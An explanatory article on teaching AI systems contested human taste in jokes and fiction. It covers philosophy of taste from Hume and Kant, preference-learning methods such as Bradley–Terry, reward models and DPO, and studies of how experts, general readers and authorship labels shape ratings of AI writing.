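# Humor and aesthetic judgment as tests of whether AI can learn contested human taste

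## What there is to learn when people disagree about what is funny or beautiful

Teaching AI human taste means building systems that can predict which jokes people will find funny and which poems, pictures or songs they will think good, and then using those predictions to produce better ones. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can already write jokes and verse in any quantity. Choosing the good ones is harder, because people disagree about which those are and there are no correct answers to check against. Researchers study the problem partly because they want better jokes, and partly because the usual method, learning from people's recorded preferences, is also how companies shape the general behavior of their assistants.

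Humor and art lack ground truth, an answer that someone can check independently of anyone's opinion. Mathematical proofs have it in the purest form, since a computer program can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones. Factual questions have it too, though checking can be harder. A surveyor can settle a dispute over a mountain's height, and the mountain has a height even if nobody has measured it. But if four people laugh at a joke and two do not, no further measurement can settle whether it is funny, because the laughter was the evidence. With a poem, though, a reader who finds it flat may reread the last stanza on a friend's advice, come to like it, and say that they missed something the first time. The friend proved nothing, but the reader would consider this more than a change of mood.

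When people disagree about which of two cartoon captions is funnier, we can still check how many prefer each one. If 62 people out of 100 preferred the first caption, a program that predicted 62 was right. It is harder to say whether the first caption is therefore funnier, and philosophers have argued about that kind of inference since long before machine learning existed.

### Good critics, demands without proof, and blameless differences

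In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume warns that a shared vocabulary can hide differences in taste. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and criticizes affectation, but critics disagree about particular works because they mean different things by these words. The same problem arises when a scoring guide tells people to reward "originality". Hume then gives a fair account of the argument against any standard of taste, which is that a feeling refers to nothing outside itself and so cannot be mistaken. On this view, a thousand people may have a thousand different feelings about one object and all be right.

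Hume counters that nobody would listen to someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton. To explain how one person's taste can be better than another's, he borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men sample a cask of wine. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. On this account, the drinker feels the pleasure, but qualities in the wine cause it, and some people detect those qualities better than others. Hume concludes that a good judge of art needs good sense, fine perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that where such judges agree, their joint verdict is the standard.

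One objection is that nobody knows who these judges are, and the standard is circular if we recognize them by their liking for good works. Hume answers that whether a person has practice or prejudices is a question of fact, which people can argue over like any other. He adds the test of time, noting that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London. This answer works better for some of the five qualifications than for others. It is easy to count how many poems a critic has read, but fineness of perception is harder to establish because there is usually no physical evidence to check it against. Hume concedes that the two wine tasters would have been just as right if no one had found the key in the cask, but much less able to show it.

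In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant agreed that a judgment of beauty rests on a feeling of pleasure, but denied that critics could settle it. *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an excerpt from the opening of that book, gives the example that philosophers still use. A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction "pleasant to me". But if he calls a house or a poem beautiful, "beautiful for me" would be laughable, because he is requiring everyone to feel the same pleasure and finding fault with those who don't. Kant's reason is that this pleasure does not depend on appetite or advantage. Viewers who want nothing from a palace can find nothing particular to themselves that explains their pleasure in it, so they conclude that it comes from something all people share.

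Yet nobody can enforce the demand for agreement. Kant writes that a hundred people praising a poem may make a reader doubt his own judgment, but neither they nor a critic's rules can make him find it beautiful. Even if a cook lists a dish's ingredients and every one is the guest's favorite, the guest still has to taste it. Kant also refuses to base the claim to agreement on a count of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003, revised 2023) rejects as "not particularly plausible" his deeper explanation, which traces the pleasure to a free interplay of imagination and understanding. But it keeps his description of judgments of taste, in which people claim to be correct, as they do in factual judgments, while relying on a feeling, as they do in mere likings.

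The remaining view is that two people can disagree about taste with neither at fault. Hume resisted the sweeping version, which holds for all works and all people, but accepted a modest version, in which some differences are blameless because they come from temperament or the customs of one's country. A reader's favorite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and it would be pointless to argue the reader out of any of these preferences. Hume mentions comedy in particular as hard to carry from one era or nation to another.

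The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the sweeping version, which holds that no judgment of taste is better than another. People who profess it still judge music and furniture as if some judgments were better than others, and anyone who believes it can never admit to having been wrong. Neither objection refutes the modest version. Surveys have not settled the matter either. Cova and Pain (2012) used survey evidence to question whether ordinary people claim correctness for their taste, but the encyclopedia replies that ticked boxes are a poor guide to how people think. Judgments of jokes seem closer to judgments of wine than judgments of poems do, since people tend to stop discussing a joke once someone says "I didn't find it funny," while "I don't see what's good about Milton" would invite discussion.

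### What a machine could aim at

If nobody's feeling outranks anybody else's and one joke has to go out to everyone, the natural aim is to pick the joke that a given population would rate highest on average. Kant allowed that a host who knows how to please a whole table of guests has taste of a sort, but he held that the rules such a host follows are only general, true of most people and open to exceptions. On his view, a machine that learns from votes could become as good at pleasing people as an excellent host, but that wouldn't settle whether the things it chose were beautiful.

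Under Hume's view, an AI system should learn to predict the verdict of good critics. Public ratings are uncertain evidence of that verdict, and the developer has to say who counts as a good critic and defend the choice. If people can differ in taste without anyone being wrong, the system should instead predict what each person likes, which requires knowing who the user is.

Hume's Latin authors show how much the targets can differ. A recommender built for average liking would give everyone the one author who does best across all ages. One built on the critics' verdict would recommend Ovid, Horace and Tacitus, and leave out an inferior writer whom the public preferred. One built for each person's own liking would recommend Ovid to the reader of twenty and Tacitus to the reader of fifty. In practice the targets overlap, since people's ratings mix shared and private taste in proportions that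 researchers can measure. The wish to respect private taste is one motive for pluralistic alignment, the design of AI that reflects real differences among people.

When people don't agree on what a system should achieve, they can disagree about whether it works. Jacob Coxon, formerly of the AI company Anthropic, described such a dispute in an October 2026 interview with *New York Magazine*, quoted in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026). By his account, colleagues announced in a chat channel that a specially trained Claude had solved humor, and he replied that it clearly had not.

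Developers can't use a theory of humor in place of asking people what is funny, because the two accounts that come up most often both depend on the listener. According to incongruity theories, a joke sets up one expectation and then breaks it in a way that makes sense on a second reading: a patient says he broke his arm in two places, and the doctor advises him to stop going to those places. Whether a joke breaks an expectation depends on what the listener expected. The benign-violation account holds that people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, harmless, which is why a friend's insult can be funny when the same words from a stranger are not. People judge harmlessness differently depending on who might get hurt. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, which describes a system that took first place in English and Chinese in a joke-writing contest, Tikhonov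 and Ivanov (2026) conclude that no universal definition of funniness is likely to be enough for training or testing a model.

### From judgments to a training signal

The simplest judgment to collect is a rating, in which a rater (a person who scores or compares works) gives each joke a number from 1 to 5. Ratings record how strongly someone liked a joke, but two raters who like it equally may give it different scores, and the same rater may grow stricter or more tired over an afternoon. The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater says which of two jokes is better, so raters don't have to agree on what a 4 means.

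Comparisons also have drawbacks. A rater who loves one joke and hates the other gives the same answer as a rater who barely prefers one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, add that comparisons tend to favor assertive or showy answers, and recommend collecting several kinds of feedback together. Tikhonov and Ivanov, who work on jokes specifically, found that comparisons gave a steadier signal. But their website also let visitors answer that both jokes were good or both were bad. Those answers did not fit the comparison format, and the two researchers dropped them before training.

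To turn a heap of comparisons into one score per joke, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Joke A has a score sA and joke B a score sB, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(−(sA−sB)))

If joke A has a score of 1.2 and joke B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so A should win about 69 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give exactly one half. In practice, the wins and losses are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Raters also don't need to compare every pair. If B leads joke C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1.3 and should beat it about 79 times in 100, even though nobody compared A with C.

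The convenience rests on a strong assumption that each joke has one score for everybody. A 69 percent win rate might mean that every rater would choose A about seven times in ten, or that 69 of 100 raters always choose A and the other 31 always choose B. The fitted scores are identical in both cases. This hardly matters for learning what people like on average, but it removes the information needed to learn what each person likes.

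Scores for jokes that people have already judged are of little use for judging a new joke, so developers train a neural network to read any text and output a score. A network that predicts how people will rate creative works is a taste predictor. Developers call a predictor of human preference a reward model when they use it to train another model or to select that model's outputs. Training usually relies on the same formula. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Small adjustments to the network over many thousands of pairs reduce the total penalty.

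A reward model can simply filter a language model's output. Tikhonov and Ivanov had language models write 50 candidate jokes for each task, then used a preference model to rank the candidates that met the contest's rules. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The language model writes a joke, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring jokes more probable. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, weighted by a number, β.

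Direct preference optimization has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with that penalty, the reward for a text equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The ratio is the text's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. When this expression replaces s in the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each update shifts probability toward the preferred joke relative to the rejected one.

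All of this takes many human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore use LLM judges, large language models that score or compare works in place of people. An LLM judge can replace human raters when developers collect comparisons, or replace the reward model during training. Xu and colleagues point out that such judges often have to pick a single winner even when people's preferences differ.

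### Why humor and art are hard tests

In mathematics or programming, a developer who suspects that a reward model is wrong can run the proof checker or the code. With jokes, the developer can only ask more people, who may disagree. Tikhonov and Ivanov describe humor as a longstanding stress test for language generation because a joke must not only be grammatical and coherent but also work on an audience whose culture and circumstances shape the response. They suggest treating the supposedly correct labels in humor data as samples from a distribution of preferences.

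That advice goes against decades of practice in language processing, where researchers asked several people to label each example, took the majority answer as the "gold" label, and treated dissent as error. This practice looks doubtful even outside the arts. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two collections of preferences about general assistant answers, in which raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and simple mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. That kind of disagreement is more prominent with jokes and poems, and a developer can't easily dismiss it as carelessness.

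A model's general competence may reveal little about its taste. As a baseline, Tikhonov and Ivanov showed a language model pairs of jokes and asked only which was better. Its choice matched the human one 41 percent of the time on jokes from Reddit, 32 percent on a set labeled by paid raters, and 37 percent on comparisons from their own site. Random guessing would have matched about 50 percent of the time, and noise alone would not explain results so far below that. Unless the scoring counted undecided answers as misses, the model had preferences about jokes that tended to oppose people's.

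## Choosing the judges and deciding what they are told

Whether a model agrees with people about jokes or poems depends on whether the researcher asked ordinary readers, trained experts or the audience a work was written for. Hume would have picked the experts, provided they were practiced and free from prejudice. Ordinary readers are much cheaper and easier to find. The researcher must also decide whether to tell the judges who wrote the work. Fiction and poetry are good cases for comparing these choices, because researchers have shown human and AI texts to all three kinds of judge.

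### Ordinary readers

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, reported that people could not tell AI-generated poems from human ones, even though language models were much weaker then. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested readers with no expertise in poetry, who did slightly worse than chance at picking out the AI poems and rated them higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand.

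*People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), from the University of Florida, reports that researchers there found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. Sears and Weisberg (2026), of Villanova University, got a different result in *Bot or Not*, in which adults recruited online read and rated a short story. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the published version had 1,682 readers and six stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, and the researchers told some readers the truth about who wrote their story and lied to others. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher in quality and found them more absorbing. They also gave better ratings when they believed a person had written the story. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories labeled as human, according to a publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People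 cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that each person read six stories, but the researchers' own abstract describes one story per person. The difference matters because someone who reads only one story has nothing to compare it with. A reader might give a ChatGPT story four points out of five and still prefer the human story after reading both.

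The small number of stories is a bigger limitation. With 1,682 readers and six stories, about 280 people read each one, which is plenty to establish what the public thinks of those six. The results are much weaker evidence about AI and human fiction in general, since one unusually dull story could shift the average of the three human ones. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 200 stories and only 380 readers. They found the AI stories less absorbing than stories by students, and no more entertaining. The two experiments differ in other ways too, including who the human writers were, but the design with more stories is better for generalizing about fiction.

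In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg had 905 adults read both kinds of story and guess who wrote each. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, while people who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

### Writers and general readers judging the same prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of experts and ordinary readers. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, and the ordinary readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online in the United States and Britain.

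For each of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Alice Munro, three of the MFA writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, received the same instructions. Readers then saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and the experts never judged their own work.

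The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each. They cut each book into short excerpts, had a model summarize what happened in each, and trained GPT-4o to write each excerpt from its summary. They left out the passages the human writers had been asked to imitate. Then they repeated the contest with the fine-tuned versions.

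The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread because they make preferences look more lopsided than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 58 percent of the time, the odds for the AI passage are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds for the human passage are 42 to 58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 1.9. Because one set of odds is always the inverse of the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human one. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, and the others come directly from the paper.

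| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA writers | Better written | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| 516 general readers | Better written | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| 28 MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| 516 general readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

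With the prompted models, a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions about quality from the two panels. Experts chose the human passage almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned toward the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned prose is the least certain of these results. The 95 percent confidence interval for its odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI between 52 and 63 percent of the time. The two rounds are also not fully comparable, because the second used fewer authors and only one of the three models.

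The experts also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts scored 0.41 on the quality of prompted prose and the general readers 0.08. The experts' score rose to 0.67 after the AI was fine-tuned, although their preferences were now split much more evenly between human and AI writing. A shared preference for one or the other couldn't have produced that much agreement, so they must have been agreeing about which particular passages were good.

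The experts and general readers differed in more than expertise. The experts were trained in the same few programs and were judging passages by fellow students and colleagues. They received $75 for every ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but this would catch only the most hurried, since most people would need three or four minutes to read two passages of up to 450 words properly. Readers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which must have discouraged some skimming. Still, part of the difference between the groups could come from how carefully they read.

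### The audience a work is meant for

Judges may never read the genre they are rating, whether they are general readers recruited online to rate literary fiction or MFA graduates rating fantasy. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence could reach suitable judges because thousands of fantasy readers follow his blog. Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories of about 350 words each, some by AI and the rest by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, and invited people to rate them without knowing who wrote what. The four novelists have sold about 15 million books between them. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

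Lawrence asked the right audience to judge the wrong kind of work. He points out that the people who vote in his tests like books but are much less keen on short stories, especially very short ones. In a similar test two years earlier, six of the eight entries scored three stars or fewer. Lawrence thinks human authors would have won completely if the entries had been 20,000-word novellas, but he could not have found enough readers or persuaded busy authors to write them. His prediction may be wrong, particularly for newer models. But a fantasy reader's opinion of 350 words is weak evidence of what would hold that reader's attention for a whole novel, so a developer who asks the target audience should also give it the kind of work it normally reads.

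### What a label does to a rating

Researchers measure how much a judge's opinion depends on the supposed author by showing different people the same text with different labels. Any difference in the average rating must then come from the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of such experiments. There were 16, with 27,491 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). ChatGPT wrote most of the texts, including the poems that 1,440 people read in one experiment, described in the *Online Appendix*. Believing that a text was made with AI lowered people's evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

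Raj and colleagues tried to remove this penalty by using award-winning stories by human writers and labels that presented AI as a writer's tool. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the bias as very hard to overcome. Raj and colleagues leave open whether it will last as people get used to AI writing. The bias may also depend on the kind of story. In earlier work that Appel and colleagues summarize, an AI label made contemporary stories less absorbing, but the effect was smaller for science fiction.

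A penalty of 6.2 percent can change which work wins. Suppose readers who don't know who wrote the stories would give an AI story 4.0 out of 5 and a human story 3.9. If labeling the AI story as AI-written lowers its score by 6.2 percent, it falls to about 3.75, and the human story wins.

A study that only compares an AI label with a human label can't show whether readers are marking AI work down or human work up. The study also needs a group that sees no label. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argue from experiments with persuasive copy that readers favor human work rather than penalize AI work. Fiction readers may behave differently. But if this account is right, ratings collected with an honest AI label are close to what readers would give without a label, and a human label inflates ratings.

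Labels may also change which features people consider good. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used rewrites modeled on *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote in dozens of styles. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts, the original or an AI attempt, better captured a given style, and the researchers sometimes swapped the labels. Judges praised a feature under one label and criticized it under the other, even though the text was identical. The language models' bias was about 2.5 times as large as the people's, so a developer can't solve the problem by replacing people with models.

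What people say about a labeled story may not predict what they do with it. Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people begin a short story and then say how much money or work they would give to finish it. Those who saw an AI label rated the story significantly lower, but they spent as much time reading and offered as much to continue. The same was true of the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more. But Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than others. Sales depend on covers, marketing and the author's existing readers as well as the prose, so Abel and Johnson's experiment is better evidence about labels.

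Truthful authorship labels cause another problem when the ratings are used to train a reward model. If raters mark down texts labeled as AI-written, those texts will share phrasing typical of AI. The reward model usually receives the text without the label, so it will learn to give low scores to that phrasing instead, even in texts written by people. Random labels avoid this because they have no connection with the phrasing.

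### Do experts notice more, or just like different things?

Hume's story of the wine tasters suggests that experts and general readers may have differed because the MFA writers noticed faults in the prompted AI prose that the others missed. Or both groups may have noticed much the same things, but the writers had learned to dislike some of them. If experts notice more, their judgments are better evidence of what any attentive reader would think. But a developer who trains on their judgments will serve only people who share their taste if taste is all that sets the experts apart.

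The strongest evidence that experts notice more is that their choices followed measurable features of the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. The odds that an expert would choose a prompted passage as closer to the author's style fell by a factor of 6.3 from the bottom of Pangram's scale to the top, and experts' judgments of quality followed a similar pattern. General readers did not penalize passages that the program flagged. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between detection and the experts' preferences. After fine-tuning, that share fell to 1.3 percent, and the proportion of AI passages that the program flagged fell from 97 percent to 3 percent.

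This makes it unlikely that the experts were just being loyal to their colleagues, since loyal experts would have kept preferring the human passages. But a difference in taste could also explain it. Writing programs teach people to cut clichés, so their graduates will share a dislike of them whether or not other readers can spot them. Clichés also fit the distinction poorly, because a phrase that is stale to someone who has read it a hundred times may be vivid to someone meeting it for the first time, and neither reader has misread it.

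The experts may also have recognized some passages as AI and marked them down for that reason, as people do when they see a label. Hiding the author's name doesn't stop a judge from guessing. Fine-tuning removed the telltale habits, so it would have removed this penalty along with any real faults. The Villanova result, in which self-described literary expertise didn't help people spot AI, counts somewhat against this explanation, but getting into a leading writing program is much harder than calling oneself well read. A better test would give MFA writers the prompted passages with a convincing human byline. If they still chose the other passage three times out of four, suspicion of AI could not be the reason.

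Several experiments could separate perception from taste. In the one closest to finding the key in the wine cask, a researcher would take a published story, replace five fresh images with stock ones, and ask readers which version had been changed and where, without asking which they liked. If experts found the changes and general readers did not, the experts would be perceiving more. If both groups found them but still disagreed about which version was better, they would be disagreeing about taste.

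In another experiment, researchers would point out the planted changes to general readers and have them choose again. Readers who had disagreed with the experts only because they missed the changes should move toward the experts' choice and still hold to it a month later. Some would move just to please the researcher, so a control group should get equally confident notes about features that make no difference. It would also help to recruit experts from other traditions, such as romance editors or performance poets, who have plenty of practice but no training in writing for literary magazines. If they noticed the same things as the MFA writers but ranked the passages differently, that would show that expert taste differs between traditions.

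The evidence so far shows that experts respond to properties of the prose that don't affect general readers' choices, but no result shows that general readers would agree with the experts if they noticed those properties.

Ease of reading is the most popular explanation of why general readers like AI writing. Holloway notes that much of the speculation about the Villanova result assumes that many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to complexity and nuance, and Porter and Machery proposed something similar for poems. This is plausible, especially for readers who are paid by the task and read quickly. But if it were the whole explanation, general readers should have liked AI prose less after GPT-4o was trained to write like Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. Instead, they chose it more often, about 57 percent of the time before the training and 70 percent after. Ease could still explain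 this if the fine-tuned passages were also simpler than the MFA writers' imitations. To settle the question, a researcher would need an easy and a difficult version of each story, from both human and AI authors. If ease explains the preference, readers should prefer the easy versions whoever wrote them, and they should no longer favor AI when the versions are equally difficult.

### Matching judges and labels to the purpose

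A panel of general readers is the right choice for predicting how a broad public will react to a text. Because general readers agree so little, a study needs many of them to get a stable average and many works to learn anything about a type of writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. That figure is precise for those passages because so many readers took part, but another 86,000 readers wouldn't help predict reactions to passages that weren't in the quiz.

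Experts are more useful for identifying what is wrong with a text, particularly when a developer wants to remove habits that most readers don't consciously object to. They also agree with each other more, so a few of them can give a consistent verdict. But expert panels tend to be small, with 28 people in this case and 58 in *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos's study of Japanese fiction. If the experts all come from one small circle, their agreement can reflect what they were taught. Developers should recruit experts from more than one school and, if they can afford it, avoid having the same people write and judge.

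When a product has a target audience, its members are the best judges. Fantasy readers, for example, know what they want from fantasy, and their opinion needs no further justification. But the people who volunteer for such tests are usually the keenest fans, who may be more forgiving or more demanding than the average buyer.

Hiding the author is the sensible default for collecting training data, because the developer wants the model to learn from the writing. Asking judges afterward who they thought wrote each piece lets the developer estimate how their guesses affected the ratings. Truthful labels are better for predicting how a work will do in a market where readers will know its origin, though measuring what people read or pay for is safer there than relying on their ratings. False labels are useful only for measuring bias, and researchers should tell participants the truth after the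 experiment.

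## Asking for judgments and measuring how far people agree

After finding suitable judges, a developer has to decide what to ask them. The same readers will produce different data depending on whether they score works, choose between two of them or vote for favorites, and nobody can later recover information the format didn't collect. The developer also needs to know whether people who disagree have different tastes or just weren't paying attention.

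### Scores, comparisons and votes

| Format | What it records | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How much a rater likes each work | Some comparability, since raters use the scale differently | One judgment per work from each rater |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two works a rater prefers | Strength of feeling, plus ties and "both bad" if the form has no button for them | Two works to read for each answer |
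| Vote | The works a rater picks from a list | Any opinion of the works left unpicked | One click per favorite, but a whole list to read |

Scores are the most flexible format, since anyone can turn them into comparisons by checking which work scored higher. The joke-writing contest that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered collected only comparisons. On its website, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), the organizers told annotators to choose the funnier of two texts written under the same conditions. Volunteers and paid raters could skip a pair, but the organizers did not count skips, according to the MWAHAHA results page. The results therefore don't record when a rater found both jokes dreadful.

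In *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report that the organizers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems among the 37 entries did only slightly better, with overlapping confidence intervals. The jokes may have been about equally funny, or there may have been too few comparisons to show a difference. If raters had also scored the jokes, the organizers would at least know whether people found the leading ones funny.

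### How the New Yorker contest collects ratings

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Comparing every pair of captions would take about 18 million judgments per cartoon, so the magazine asks people to score captions one at a time. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of these scores, which researchers can now use to train models. The dataset contains 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions for 365 cartoons.

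The magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or make no attempt at humor. Visitors to the website then mark each remaining caption as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, which the database records as 3, 2 or 1. A typical contest draws about 780,000 ratings, or about 129 per caption. A program shows the captions that are scoring well to more visitors, so the top 5 percent receive 821 ratings on average and the bottom half about 85.

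Programs of this kind are called bandit algorithms, after the gambler who must decide which slot machine to play next while still learning what each one pays. The basic version adds a bonus to each caption's average rating so far and shows the caption with the highest total. If a caption has an average of m after n ratings, the total is

m + √(2 ln(4n²)/n)

The bonus shrinks as a caption collects ratings, so the program still shows captions with few ratings. If one caption averages 1.2 after 85 ratings and another averages 1.5 after 821, the first gets a bonus of 0.49 and the second a bonus of 0.19. Both total 1.69, so they have about the same priority. Some contests used a refinement designed for ratings with only a few possible values.

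Collecting more ratings for the captions that do well is a good way to find a winner, and it spares volunteers from reading thousands of weak ones. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the averages for the top captions are about three times as precise as those for the bottom half. A researcher studying why captions fail has to work with the least precise data.

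The average rating is 1.21, so at least 78 percent of the ratings must have been "unfunny". Even the ten best captions in each contest average 1.82, below "somewhat funny". A caption could average 1.82 because 82 percent of raters found it somewhat funny and the rest found it unfunny, or because 41 percent found it funny and 59 percent found it unfunny. Raters disagree much more in the second case, though the average is the same.

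The ranking is also a poor guide to what an individual will choose. When Zhang and colleagues showed paid crowd workers one caption from the top ten and one from around 1,000th place, the workers chose the higher-ranked caption about 61 percent of the time. They did slightly worse when they compared groups of ten captions from each level, but a former cartoon editor of the magazine got 94 percent of those group comparisons right. The editor had spent years choosing captions for the same readership, so the score reflects knowledge of that audience as well as of humor.

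### Why voters should not see earlier votes

Researchers have collected many votes from websites for Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny replies to a prompt. For example, one player answered the prompt "a taxi driver who has awakened" with "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" On Bokete, one of the largest of these sites, people can see how many votes each reply already has. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, point out that this biases the votes toward early replies, which have longer to collect them, and toward replies that are already popular.

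If one of two equally funny replies goes up an hour before the other, it may have ten votes by the time the second appears. Some visitors will read the popular one first, and some will find it funnier because others did. *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (2025) provides experimental evidence for the second effect. People rated jokes as funnier when they heard laughter afterward than when they got a neutral response. A vote count is a weaker signal than laughter, but it could work in the same way.

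Letting voters see earlier votes is a particular problem when the aim is to measure agreement. If the tenth voter copies the first nine, the data will show ten people with the same taste, and a researcher will overestimate how widely people share that taste. The bias can't be removed afterward, because nobody knows how the tenth person would have voted alone.

In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) therefore took their data from a different site, Oogiri Sogo, which hides vote counts until voting closes. They kept 908 prompts that each drew at least 100 votes. These prompts average about 96 replies, compared with about eight in an earlier collection from Bokete. They argue that a voter with only eight replies to choose from may settle for the least bad one.

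Long lists have a drawback too, because many replies get no votes. The average prompt received 172 votes, fewer than two per reply. A reply with no votes may have bored everyone, but it may also have been many people's fourth favorite, or sat near the bottom of a list that few people finished. Murakami and colleagues treat these replies as reasonable examples of unfunny ones. They paired a highly voted reply with one that had no votes for the same prompt, and asked 21 crowd workers which was funnier. The majority picked the highly voted reply for only 59 of 100 prompts.

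Murakami and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers and the site's users were different kinds of people. Chance is another possible explanation, since the highly voted replies in their analysis had only about 8.5 votes each. Sakabe and colleagues got a much clearer result using 200 prompts whose winning replies were especially popular. Four people scored each reply from 0 to 4. Replies with the most votes averaged 2.56, those with a middling number 1.91, and those with the fewest 1.23. Votes do track funniness, but developers should be wary of relying on only a few.

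### Krippendorff's alpha

To say how far raters agree, researchers need a measure that allows for luck. If nearly every caption in a contest is unfunny, two people who click "unfunny" without reading will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by comparing the disagreement about each work with the disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole collection:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement within works ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

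An alpha of 1 means complete agreement. An alpha of 0 means that two people's ratings of the same joke differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random from the whole set of jokes, and a negative alpha means they differ more. For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings.

If two raters each score three jokes, and their six scores are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the average squared difference across all 15 possible pairs of scores is 4. This is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha then depends on who gave which score to which joke.

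| Case | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Average squared difference within jokes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Same order, different strictness | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Opposite order | 1 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 6 | −0.5 |

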